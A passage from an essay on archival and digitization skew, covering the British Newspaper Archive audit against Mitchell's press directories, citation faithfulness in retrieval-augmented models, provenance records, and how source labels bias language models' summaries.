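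Ketelaar took the example of the children from the anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler, who has worked on those archives for decades. Many historians of empire read official records "against the grain", looking for signs of resistance that officials had played down. In *Colonial Archives and the Arts of Governance* (2002), Stoler advises reading along the grain first, which means studying what officials repeated, what they left out, which mistakes they made consistently and who copied from whom. These patterns show what officials could and could not write. Reading this way also recovers failed plans and improbable fears, which historians looking for resistance tend to skip because nothing came of them.

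A historian reading along the grain would count the letters differently. Eighty-one managers blamed outside agitators. If they all used the same few phrases, they may have been following a circular from head office, and their letters would then be closer to one statement than to 81 observations. The letters would be much better evidence about the company than about the cause of the strike. A model can search thousands of documents for shared wording faster than any historian, but it would need the circular, or some knowledge of how the company worked, to establish why the wording matched.

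### Filling a gap, estimating it or marking it

Sometimes almost no record survives for historians to reread. *Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) concerns two girls who died aboard the slave ship *Recovery*. In 1792 a court tried the captain, John Kimber, for murdering them and acquitted him on both charges. One girl appears in testimony about her flogging, and the other, whom the crew called Venus, appears in a few lines of cross-examination that give little more than that name and the claim that she had the pox. Hartman adds that no autobiography survives by any woman who endured the Atlantic crossing as a captive.

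Hartman considered writing a scene in which the girls comforted each other, but decided against it because she would really have been writing it to console herself. She instead proposes "critical fabulation", in which the writer rearranges the elements of the recorded story, tells it from conflicting points of view and openly imagines what might have happened, but refuses to fill the gaps or provide a satisfying ending. Hartman concedes that the resulting account still depends on ledgers, captains' logs and trial records, and that it repeats their omissions.

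Other historians of slavery have been more hopeful. Helton et al., in *The Question of Recovery*, trace the effort to recover the history of Africans in the Americas back to the abolitionists. Later scholars found ways to reread hostile records for Black voices. But according to an influential newer argument, the violence of slavery was so great, and its archive so limited, that no amount of recovery could properly describe it.

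Part of this disagreement disappears once someone specifies what is missing. Esch can estimate how many charters Lucca's notaries wrote, because notaries worked at a fairly regular rate. Trouillot could restore the colonel because the evidence existed. Nobody can estimate what Venus thought. The workers' missing letters fall between these cases, because the register gives their number and the ten surviving letters weakly indicate what the others said. A coverage statement should therefore treat each gap separately, giving a figure for some and admitting ignorance about others.

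A deeper disagreement is about whether an archive has anything to be skewed from. Esch asks whether surviving records show past reality to scale or distort it, which assumes that the past had proportions. Ketelaar gives up the assumption of a single reality or meaning and looks for many, "no one better than the other". Trouillot rejects both the view that power plays no part in historians' accounts and the view that history is one fiction among others, since buildings, bodies and censuses limit what anyone can credibly claim. Oexle (2004) writes in *Was ist eine historische Quelle?* that historians' definitions of a source have depended largely on their theories of knowledge since the nineteenth century. Esch's position is more convincing for countable matters, such as how many workers wrote to the mediator, because the correct answer is 280, not ten. Ketelaar's is more convincing for what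 the strike meant, because there may be no correct distribution to restore.

Hartman's restraint also has a practical use, because a language model can compose a plausible letter from an aggrieved worker in seconds. Hartman tells readers which parts are imagined. Without that notice, a sentence in a summary about what "the workers felt" would hide the gap that a coverage statement is supposed to reveal.

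### What search engines changed

Digitization adds another round of selection, and historians have been slow to report its effects on their own work. In *Illusionary Order* (2013), Milligan examined 1,025 dissertations on Canadian history from 1997 to 2010. He converted their 444,708 pages to text and counted how often the names of several newspapers appeared. Two national newspapers, the *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail*, became searchable online in 2002, partway through this period.

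| Newspaper | Mentions in 1998 (67 dissertations) | Mentions in 2010 (69 dissertations) |
|---|---|---|
| *Toronto Star* | 74 | 753 |
| *Globe and Mail* | 58 | 708 |
| *Montreal Gazette* | 136 | 162 |
| *Toronto Telegram* | 31 | 19 |

Mentions of the *Star* rose from about one per dissertation to about 11. The *Gazette* and the *Telegram*, which had no comparable database, changed little. Counts for single years can mislead, since one dissertation supplied more than half of all mentions of the *Globe* in 2008, but the pattern held when Milligan removed outliers. More students were using the two papers, too. Between 1997–2002 and 2005–2010, the share of dissertations that mentioned the *Star* at least once rose from 18.5% to 33%, and the share for the *Globe* from 28% to 42%. (Milligan left a gap of three years because students need time to finish.)

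Milligan points out that cuts at Canada's national archive, pressure to graduate faster and a lack of travel money may have contributed. These would push students toward online sources in general, so they help explain why a database had such an effect rather than offering a rival explanation. The effect on the dissertations' content is less certain. Milligan found no clear change in their broad topics, and the smaller shifts could have had other causes. The evidence shows that search changed which newspapers historians relied on, but not that it changed their conclusions.

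Milligan found that historians rarely if ever acknowledged the shift, so readers of the dissertations had little chance of noticing it. A footnote to the *Star* looks the same whether its author read a year of microfilm or typed in a keyword. Gaps in the databases were also hard to see. A search runs on text that software has extracted from the page images, but the user sees only the image of a matching page. The software of the time read about 80% to 90% of the main text correctly in modern newspapers, while accuracy was about 40% for the worst collections from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Early programs could also lose any word hyphenated at the end of a line. Because of these errors, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the word is absent from the pages.

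Putnam's *The Transnational and the Text-Searchable* (2016) focuses on what historians learned while looking for records. Historians can now "find without knowing where to look", which Putnam considers the key change. Before full-text search, a historian who wanted to study events abroad had to learn which archive might hold the records, write to it, travel there and read widely around the subject, and usually came to know a good deal about the place. Search removes the expense of that process, but also the learning that came with it.

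The older method had its own skew. National governments paid for archives, libraries and catalogues that covered their own territory, which made it easy to follow a story within a country and hard to find out whether it continued across the border. Full-text search reveals those connections. Putnam warns that historians may now give too much weight to people and ideas that moved between countries and too little to local conditions, which keyword searches are less likely to find. A language model that answers from retrieved passages is in an even weaker position than a historian using search, because it may receive a paragraph without the rest of the newspaper.

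### A list of questions for a corpus

Much of this practice can be written as questions. Ketelaar asks who created the archive, when and why, where they kept it, who used it and who decided what to keep. For digital research, the American Historical Association also asks why a search returned a particular result and why someone digitized the document at all. The table combines these with questions from the other historians and applies them to the strike.

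| Question | Where the answer usually lies | Answer for the strike letters |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote, to whom and with what aim? | The documents | 90 managers and ten workers, to influence a mediator |
| Whom do the writers discuss who never writes? | The documents | The alleged agitators |
| Do many documents share the same wording? | The documents | A model could check this |
| Who kept the documents, and why? | Provenance notes | The company filed copies of managers' letters |
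| Who sorted, labeled or discarded them? | The archive's own files, if it kept any | Unknown |
| Why did someone digitize them, and how well can a search read them? | The digitizer's documentation | Unknown |
| How many documents once existed? | An outside list | 400, according to the register |
| Who could not write, or did not dare to? | Knowledge of the factory and the period | Unknown |
| What could a writer not say to this reader? | Knowledge of the institution | Unknown |
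| Who has told the story since, and from which records? | Later histories | Unknown |

A model can attempt the first three questions using only the corpus, and it has the advantage of being able to read it all. The second question is surprisingly useful here, since eighty-one managers blame agitators but the corpus contains no letter from anyone who admits to being one.

The remaining questions depend on institutions, which the documents seldom explain. Letters don't normally record who later removed papers from the file. Sometimes nobody recorded it. Ketelaar endorses the complaint that no standards require archivists to document their decisions or explain their assumptions. To get better answers, for instance from a chatbot attached to its collection, an archive could write down what its staff know about how the collection came about.

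Many of these historians would be uneasy with such a list. Stoler (2009), in *The Pulse of the Archive*, explicitly declines to treat colonial archives as "skewed and biased sources" and studies them as places where officials worked out their fears and their authority. On this view, a checklist treats the archive's faults as errors to correct, when they are the most interesting thing about it. A checklist also accepts the archive's own categories. Sorting the strike letters into "managers" and "workers" follows the company's view of the factory and leaves no obvious place for a foreman who joined the strike or a woman who did piecework for the factory at home. Archives also differ in what they leave out, so a model that fills in the same ten lines each time may produce a longer boilerplate caveat.

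The best reply is that the list is meant only to stop a reader from mistaking 81% of the surviving letters for the opinion of a factory, which doesn't require a full understanding of the company's archive. Trouillot accepts generalizations that help people understand particular cases, as long as nobody treats them as blueprints. Even when a question can't be answered, stating exactly what is missing is useful, because a historian who reads "nobody recorded who discarded the other letters" knows what to look for next. Because of the point about categories, the list needs an eleventh question, about who drew up the groups that the summary counts. The list can't show which question matters most for a given corpus. In Lucca it was why people kept land deeds, and Esch could answer it only by knowing what a deed was for.

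## Comparing a digitised collection with an outside list: British newspapers

Victorian newspapers have a real equivalent of the strike mediator's imaginary register, Charles Mitchell's *Newspaper Press Directory*. It first appeared in 1846 and came out every year from 1856. Advertisers used it to choose where to buy space, so it gave each newspaper's town, price and declared politics. In 1861 the Post Office treated it as the authoritative list of London and provincial papers. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) used the directory to find out which papers are missing from the British Newspaper Archive, a searchable website that many historians rely on. They call their method the Environmental Scan.

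The archive grew out of a partnership between the British Library and Findmypast, a family-history company. Beelen and colleagues note that such deals can leave a company free to choose what to scan, by criteria unknown to outsiders. The copy they obtained in 2021 held about 1,600 titles from 1780 to 1920 and almost 150 billion words, with only minimal catalogue data. Mitchell's directory lists the *Brackley Observer* as a Liberal paper costing a penny halfpenny in 1858. A model working from the catalogue data could identify an article as coming from the *Observer*, but could not identify the paper's politics or price.

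### Linking the directory to the archive

The researchers turned scans of the directories into a table, corrected 53 editions by hand, and linked the entries to the archive's titles. For issues from before 1846, they used the newspaper's earliest entry in the directories, which assumes that the newspaper hadn't changed its politics. Some digitized titles had no match, and a damaged edition from the late 1890s causes a dip in the number of links. Titles without a match have no recorded politics, so they drop out of any political comparison.

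The political labels needed more judgment. Newspapers described themselves, and the directories contain about 120 different descriptions. One London paper, the *Morning Advertiser*, used five within a few years. Beelen and colleagues sorted the descriptions into seven groups: Conservative, Liberal, Radical, Independent, Neutral, other and unlabeled. Independent papers had no party, while Neutral ones tended to avoid politics altogether. The order of the terms in a description could change a paper's group, since the researchers counted papers labeled "liberal; conservative" as Conservative and those labeled "conservative; liberal" as Independent.

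### What is missing

Beelen and colleagues separate three kinds of bias. Missingness is the share of the printed press that nobody has digitized. Divergence is the difference between the make-up of the digitized papers and a standard the researcher chooses, and it corresponds to skew when that standard is the target population. A collection can have high missingness and no divergence, like the bridge letters when the clerk kept every tenth one without opening any. Partisanship is the political slant of the papers' language, which would be present even in a complete archive of a partisan press.

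About 20% of the titles once printed in Britain were in the archive by 2021. The share falls almost continuously from about 1860, even though the archive holds more titles from the second half of the nineteenth century than from the first. In the 1860s and 1870s, publishers launched papers faster than the number of digitised titles rises for those years. A historian could therefore find more articles from the 1880s than from the 1850s while seeing a smaller share of the press. London papers are also less likely to be in the archive than provincial ones.

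The digitized papers differ politically from the press as a whole. For almost the entire period, the Liberal share is about 10 percentage points higher in the archive than in the directories. Conservative papers are also over-represented, but by less. Neutral papers are under-represented in the third quarter of the century, and Independent papers most of all in the fourth, generally by around 5 points. Together, these two groups made up a third of all titles from 1860 and were the largest bloc by the 1890s. Most histories of the Victorian press emphasize party politics, so a model trained on them would be unlikely to flag the archive's mix as unusual.

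To illustrate a 10-point difference, suppose Liberal papers made up 30% of the press and 40% of the archive, and the archive held a fifth of all titles. It would then hold about 27% of the Liberal titles and 17% of the others. With the directory as an outside list, an auditor can also calculate Meng's data defect correlation. In this example, the error is 0.10, the middle term of the formula is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the correlation is about 0.11.

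The effect on a summary may still be small. If 80% of the digitized Liberal papers and 40% of the other digitized papers supported a reform, the archive would show 56% support. Reweighting to the directory's proportions gives 52%. This 4-point correction is the 10-point difference in the Liberal share multiplied by the 40-point difference in support. But it relies on the assumption that the digitized papers in each group resemble the missing ones. We can't check this against the directory, which lists each paper's politics but not its view of the reform. Without the assumption, support among all papers could be anywhere from 11% to 91%.

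### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

To follow skew across decades, Beelen and colleagues needed a single number for the difference between two sets of shares. They chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Let *P* be the shares in the collection, *Q* the shares in the standard and *M* the average of the two. Then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares departs from another. KL(*P* ‖ *M*) multiplies each group's share in *P* by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the group's share in *M*, then adds up the results. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no group in common. It also stays finite when a group is missing from the collection.

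Suppose 10% of the papers in a collection are Liberal and 90% Conservative, and the standard is an even split. The average is then 30% and 70%, and

KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.168

KL(*Q* ‖ *M*) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.126.

The JSD is the average of these, about 0.147.

The number is useful for comparing one year with another but would mean little in a coverage statement. A collection that was 90% Liberal would also score 0.147, so the score doesn't show which group is over-represented. Its size is also hard to interpret. If Liberal papers make up 40% of a collection and 30% of the press, the JSD is only about 0.008, which looks negligible even though the gap is 10 percentage points. Beelen and colleagues recover the direction of the skew by calculating how much each political group contributes to the total.

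### Three standards for one collection

The JSD depends on the standard, and the researchers use three. Proportional representation takes the shares in the directories as the standard. Equal representation gives every group the same share. Weighted representation falls between them, raising the shares of small groups without making them equal to the large ones. For a group with *c* titles out of *N*, the weighted score is

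*c* / (*N* + *pc*),

and dividing each score by the total turns the scores into shares. The researcher chooses *p*. Setting it to zero gives the proportional standard, and as it grows the shares approach equality.

A hypothetical press has 1,000 titles, of which 900 support the main parties and 100 are Radical. With *p* = 10, their scores are 0.09 and 0.05, so the weighted standard is about 64% main-party and 36% Radical. The table compares two possible collections with each standard.

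| Collection (main parties / Radical) | JSD from proportional (90/10) | JSD from weighted (64/36) | JSD from equal (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.147 |
| 64/36 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.015 |

The first collection matches the press exactly by the proportional standard but is badly unbalanced by the equal standard. If a library added Radical papers until it had the second collection, its holdings would be worse by the proportional standard but better by the other two.

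The real archive behaves similarly. By the proportional standard, it becomes less representative for the 1860s and starts to recover from 1870. By the other two standards, its bias mostly declines over the century, although the decline is modest once the comparison includes Radical and unlabeled papers. The proportional standard also shows no overall bias against Radical papers, because there were so few of them. By the weighted standard, Radical papers are under-represented, and the shortage shrinks between the 1850s and 1870s and then grows again, although Beelen and colleagues warn that the small numbers make this uncertain. The three standards give largely the same result for party papers, which are over-represented at the expense of Independent and Neutral ones.

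A historian asking what British newspapers printed needs the proportional standard. One comparing how Liberals and Radicals argued would do better with something closer to equal shares. None of the three standards is enough for a historian of working-class opinion. The working classes were most of the population, but few papers were written for them, so even a collection that represented the press perfectly would give them little space.

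### Skew that changed as the archive grew

The archive's skew also depends on which version a historian uses. Beelen and colleagues put the titles in approximate order of digitization and recalculated the divergence after every 25 titles. The early projects, led by the public body JISC and then the publisher Gale, favored party papers, first Conservative and then Liberal. After about a third of the titles, the selection shifted sharply toward Neutral papers, which the early projects had largely ignored. The researchers link the shift to a change of audience, from academics to people researching local and family history. They think the early skew was almost certainly unintended, since the curators had wanted long-running, "serious" papers from different regions.

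Growth made the whole archive more representative by the proportional standard. But the JISC and Gale collections are still distributed separately, and their providers don't tell users how the political mix differs. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections*, had already applied the Environmental Scan to the JISC papers alone. A model that attached the 2025 figures to a summary of the JISC collection would be describing the wrong corpus.

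### Does a paper's politics matter?

Political skew matters because papers with different politics printed different things. The researchers looked for words that separated the groups consistently from year to year. "Diocese", "gentry" and "earl" distinguished Conservative papers, "chapel", "miner" and "people" distinguished Liberal ones, and sporting terms distinguished Neutral ones. A summary of what Victorian newspapers covered would therefore probably have too much party politics and too little sport if it treated the archive as the whole press. Word counts are a crude test, since two papers can use the same word to make opposite arguments, but they show that politics is a feature worth matching.

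The word lists also revealed errors by the software that converts page images to text. These errors made up 42.5% of the words most distinctive of Liberal papers, compared with 13% for Neutral papers and 1.5% for Conservative ones. Papers costing a penny or less had a similar problem, perhaps because of poor paper and ink. These percentages are not error rates for whole newspapers, but they suggest that a keyword search will miss more in Liberal papers. The archive holds too many Liberal titles, but searching it may favor Conservative text. Beelen and colleagues do not measure the net effect, and a model that accounted only for the surplus of Liberal titles could get the direction of the skew wrong.

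### Limits of the directories

Mitchell's directories had their own biases. Their categories imposed an order on the press, and publishers tried to exaggerate their papers' reach or age. The directories also left out several suffragette publications that the archive now treats as newspapers. An auditor who relied on the directories alone would not notice if a collection also lacked those papers.

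The comparison also counts titles, since the directories do not show how many issues each paper printed. In a collection of five Liberal dailies with 300 issues a year each and five Neutral weeklies with 52, Liberal papers would make up half the titles but 85% of the issues. A title also counts as digitized whether the archive holds its full run or only part of it. There are no reliable circulation figures after the 1850s, so a paper that thousands of people read counts the same as one that hardly anyone bought.

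Beelen and colleagues say the Environmental Scan is for understanding a corpus, not correcting it, and they consider an unbiased sample unattainable. That seems right for the archive as a whole. A limited correction, such as the one from 56% to 52% above, can still be worth making if the summary states the assumptions behind it.

### Writing the finding into a summary

To report this skew, a model would need the title and date of every article it used, the directory entries linked to those titles, the rules for grouping political labels and the version of the archive. A system that received only passages of text could not do the counting. The researchers have publicly released the directory data and word counts linked to it, so a research agent could in principle download them. *The 'Environmental Scan' at work* (2023) suggests that the method could be repeated for other countries.

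Suppose a historian asks how the press debated a reform, and the model's main finding is that most papers argued along party lines. A coverage statement could say:

> This summary draws on the 2021 holdings of the British Newspaper Archive, which covered about 20% of British newspaper titles. Compared with Mitchell's press directories, the archive over-represents Liberal papers by about 10 percentage points and under-represents Independent and Neutral papers, generally by around 5 points. The finding that most papers argued along party lines therefore probably overstates how partisan the press was. This comparison counts titles, not issues or readers, and the directories omit several suffragette papers.

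If the model read only 60 articles, it should also give their political mix, because the search that selected them may have made the skew larger or smaller. For a question about working-class opinion, the statement should instead start with how few papers represented working people.

### The dispute over talkie

Historians have raised similar concerns about old texts used to train a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presented a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. Its developers hope to learn, among other things, how well such a model can predict later events. That July, Polay, Farr and Jack criticized them in *The Archive is Not a Toy* for relying on text that was easy to find and ready to use instead of building a representative corpus. They argue that the chatbot presents a narrow,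 largely elite view of the past, including its racism, as the voice of 1930. Five months before the release, Farr had met two of the developers and asked what the corpus would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps. By the historians' account, the developers showed only vague interest.

The developers do not appear to have replied to the essay directly, but they had already explained some of their choices. Levine and colleagues chose the cutoff because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. They used mainly English text because checking the data requires knowing the documents well, and they call adding other languages a high priority. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, they left offensive material in because removing it would distort the historical record. Greg Leppert, who runs the Harvard project that supplied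 much of the text, praised their efforts to make the data reflect history rather than the output of modern AI tools.

Leppert's praise and the historians' criticism are compatible, because a developer can transcribe and date every book carefully and still have a collection that leaves out most people. The historians concede that the handwritten, ephemeral and multilingual sources they want mostly do not exist in machine-readable form, so the developers could not simply have chosen a representative corpus. But the developers could have published a list of the titles they used, which would let anyone compare talkie's British newspapers with Mitchell's directories. Levine said at the launch, in a post quoted by Simon Willison, that the team would do its best to share the data or the scripts to reproduce it. The sources were still unreleased when the historians wrote in July, so they had to infer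 the corpus's make-up from public descriptions.

The chatbot hides some answers behind a notice that they may be inappropriate. Polay and colleagues would replace that notice with a warning that the content is probably incomplete and at best a narrow perspective on the past. Their warning would be more accurate, but still boilerplate.

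## Citations, records of origin and a profile of the sources

The historians who criticized talkie had no list of its sources. A model that summarizes a folder of documents is easier to check because it can cite the documents it used. Records of what each document is and how it got into the folder can reveal skew, but those citations will not.

### Linking statements to documents

A model can cite sources while it writes, by adding the numbers of relevant documents it has been given to each sentence. It can also write a draft first and then look for documents that support each sentence. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind, nearly all with the same small model. On a set of factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the expected citations. Citing afterwards scored 75% for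 correctness and included 74% of the expected citations. Retrieval mattered more than timing, and on the same claims it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

Even a correct citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe "post-rationalization", in which a model states a claim it learned in training and cites a document that happens to agree. They found that up to 57% of citations lacked a genuine link to the document. For example, a model might repeat a textbook's claim that agitators caused strikes in this period and cite a manager's letter that agrees. The reader would mistake the textbook's view for evidence from the archive.

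Some tools trace a model's output back to its training data instead. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match the output word for word. A match shows that the training data contained the words, but not that they led the model to produce them. Identifying the training examples that cause a model to state a given fact is a separate task, which *TRAK* (2023) calls fact tracing. If a model stated from memory that workers sent 280 letters to the mediator, fact tracing could in principle find the book it learned this from. But fact tracing requires access to the training data, and there is little research on it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers and found 126 approaches that cite external documents but only 25 that rely on what the model learned in training.

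### Perfect citations from one side

The usual measures of citation quality come from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their cited documents taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. As *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains, the test for precision is to remove one document and check whether the others still support the sentence. If they do, and the removed document could not support the sentence by itself, the citation was irrelevant.

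Here is how a four-sentence summary of some strike letters would score.

| Sentence | Letters cited | What the letters contain | Sentence supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cut wages in March. | 12 | Letter 12 reports the cut | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Managers in two departments blamed agitators. | 3, 41 | Each letter covers one department | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The strike lasted three weeks. | 7, 8 | Letter 7 gives the length; letter 8 is about coal | Yes | 1 of 2 |
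| The strikers had used up their savings. | 20 | Letter 20 does not mention savings | No | 0 of 1 |

The letters support three of the four sentences, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations are useful, so precision is 67%. If the model drops letter 8 and replaces letter 20 with letter 33, which does mention the savings, both scores rise to 100%, even if managers wrote all five letters it now cites. Neither formula depends on who wrote a document or on what the folder lacks, so someone could remove all ten workers' letters without changing either score.

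A fully cited summary can still leave out a great deal. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation*, built summaries from sentences in patients' notes and linked each one to its source. In their main training set, about 64,000 of 74,000 sentences were labeled to be discarded. The researchers say this imbalance made the summaries terse. Any summary has to omit most of its material, but the links don't show whether the right sentences were omitted.

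These measures can even penalize a coverage statement. No single letter supports the sentence "Managers wrote 90 of these 100 letters", so a system that scores every sentence would mark it as unsupported unless the sentence cited the whole folder. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that not all statements need citations. Statements about the corpus as a whole should link to a table of counts. Schreieder and colleagues sorted 300 existing measures into seven dimensions, including correctness, relevance and retrieval, but none of the seven covers whether the sources represent a population.

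### Recording where a document came from

A useful record of origin gives the author's position, the recipient, the place and the language, as well as the document's author, date and keeper. It also shows who copied or scanned the document and which version the model received. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard way to represent such histories. PROV has three basic elements: entities, which are things such as a letter or a scan; activities, which make or change entities; and agents, which are the people, organizations or programs responsible for activities. Links between these elements form a chain of custody.

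| Entity | Derived from | Activity | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the mediator | None | Writing | A manager |
| File copy | Letter | Copying | The company's clerk |
| Scan | File copy | Scanning | A library |
| Searchable text | Scan | Text recognition | The library's software |
| Passage | Searchable text | Splitting | The RAG system |
| Sentence in the summary | Passage | Summarizing | A language model |

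Citations usually cover only the last step. The second row is the most useful for detecting skew, because it shows that the letter survived through the company's files. PROV can also record the destruction of an entity. An archivist with the mediator's register could therefore create entries for all 400 original letters, showing that each was destroyed in the fire and that only 100 have a surviving copy. But PROV is only a format, so someone still has to supply the information.

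Other forms of documentation describe a whole collection. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed questions for a dataset's creators. Several directly concern skew, such as whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set, how its creators chose the sample and whether they checked that it was representative. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, cover language data. They record why the texts were chosen, which varieties of language they contain, who spoke or wrote them and in what circumstances. For the strike folder, a datasheet could state the selection rule in one sentence: "These are mainly the company's file copies of managers' letters, and most workers' letters are missing." The datasheet should be this explicit because Min and colleagues found that models often overlook a gap that a description only implies.

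None of this proves that a document is true. A complete chain of custody can show that a manager wrote a letter on 4 March and that nobody has altered it since, but the manager may have been wrong or lying about the agitators. The record can also be wrong, for example if the clerk dated each copy by when it was filed instead of when it was written. The earlier estimate that 27% of writers blamed agitators describes the writers' opinions and does not mean there is a 27% chance that agitators caused the strike.

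### Building a source profile

A source profile is a table that compares what the corpus contains with what an outside list shows about the population. The following procedure produces one. In the strike example, suppose the folder contains 112 files.

1. **Collect the fields.** Record each document's writer, position, date, place, language and keeper, and note where each value came from. The library's catalogue names the writers of the strike letters but not their positions, so a model reads the letters to find them.
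2. **Remove duplicates and group copies of one original.** Seven files are second scans and five are typed transcripts of letters already in the folder, which leaves 100 letters. Suppose 30 of the managers' letters that blame agitators also repeat a paragraph from a company circular. They stay in the count of writers, because 30 people signed them, but the profile notes their common origin.
3. **Count.** Tally the letters by writer's group, date, place and language. Make a separate tally of the letters that the summary cites, because these may be more lopsided than the folder.
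4. **Compare with an outside list.** Put the counts next to those from the mediator's register, using the same categories.
5. **Report unknowns as unknown.** Keep undated letters in a category of their own and don't spread them across the known dates.

The second step affects the answer to some questions. Of the 100 writers, 81 blame agitators. If the 30 letters based on the circular are counted as one account, the figure is 52 of 71 independent accounts, or 73%. A summary should make clear whether it is counting writers or independent accounts.

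The other steps might give this profile:

| Field | The 100 letters | The 400 letters in the register | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 90 managers, 10 workers | 120 managers, 280 workers | Managers over-represented |
| Date | 64 before talks began, 21 after, 15 undated | 180 before, 220 after | Earlier letters over-represented |
| Place | 88 from the factory, 12 not stated | Not recorded | Unknown |
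| Language | All in English | Not recorded | Unknown |

The folder can be compared with the register even though 15 letters are undated. Letters from before the talks make up 64% of the folder if none of the undated letters are early, and 79% if all of them are. Both figures are well above the register's 45%, so early letters are over-represented whatever the missing dates are. The language row is less informative, because if some workers wrote in another language and none of their letters survive, neither the folder nor the register would show it.

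The profile adds three sentences to the earlier coverage statement:

> At least 64% of the 100 letters date from before the talks began, compared with 45% of those in the register, so the summary may miss views that changed during the talks. Thirty of the managers' letters repeat a paragraph from a company circular. The register does not record language, so it cannot be used to check whether letters in other languages are missing.

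Ordinary code should do most of this work because it can count every document, match names to the register and calculate shares, and it gives the same answer each time. A model that reads 100 letters and estimates the proportions may miscount, and it may not be able to read a much larger collection at once. Code can also find repeated text, but exact matching fails wherever the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that renaming the variables in computer code breaks the match at each new name. In its tests on passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method. A circular would cause the same problem if each manager inserted a different name.

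The model is more useful for work that requires reading. It can infer from the phrase "the men under me" that a writer was a manager, or recognize that two differently worded letters came from one draft. The profile should mark these judgments as inferred, and a person should check a sample of them.

### What source labels do to a model

The profile depends on labels such as "manager" and "worker", but labels can change how a model treats the documents. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three older models, which answered questions from retrieved passages and cited them. Only one passage per question contained the answer. The passages had no author labels, true labels ("human" or "LLM") or swapped labels. Adding labels changed citation quality by 3% to 18%, and all three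 models favored passages labeled "human", whoever had written them.

In one test with Llama 3, a person had written the passage containing the answer and a language model had written the others. Citation precision was 54% without authorship labels, 60% with true labels and 45% with swapped ones. The share of correct answers stayed between 76% and 79%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed that the labels affected which documents the model cited.

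Labels can also affect whether a model agrees with a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once with no author described and once with each of nine descriptions of the author. Without a named source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it for every model. It fell most for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. That model scored one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at zero when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to oppose independence.

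Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judged statements partly by whether they fit the view expected of their author. In the strike letters, nine managers went against the company's interest by blaming the wage cut, so a historian would consider their letters unusually strong evidence. A model that marks down unexpected opinions could give these letters less weight instead of more. But the experiment measured agreement with single statements, so it does not show how often this would happen in a summary.

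Source labels can skew which documents a research agent selects, before there is a corpus to profile. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models and found that several had strong preferences among news outlets, journals and shops. In one experiment, models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted with the names.

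Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found similar preferences in agents that ran their own searches for products, hotels and academic papers. In each pair of results they compared, the better result met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one. When an agent picked only one of the pair, it typically picked the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a website it favored and the better one came from a website it avoided. With the websites reversed, the figure was 2%. Such an agent could fill its corpus with material from a few favored publishers, and an accurate profile of that corpus would not explain why.

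Two studies come closer to the strike summary. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) gave three small models the life stories of 154 people, with and without a sentence stating each person's race and gender. For Black men, adding that sentence made all three models less likely to name self-awareness or personal growth among the person's values. Most of the differences across the study were small. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested summaries that each covered several news articles. Telling models each publisher's political leaning and instructing them to represent the articles proportionally worked less well than giving them step-by-step guidance on covering different viewpoints. The experiments give good reason to expect labels to influence a summary, but they don't establish how large the effect would be for an archive of letters.

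### Using labels without letting them steer the summary

Removing the labels as a remedy would take away information that readers need to interpret the letters as well as count them. "The men are content" means something different in a worker's letter than in a manager's. Some sensitivity to sources is also sensible. In Khan and colleagues' study, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. The aim is to use the labels for interpretation and for the profile without letting the model's preferences decide which letters count.

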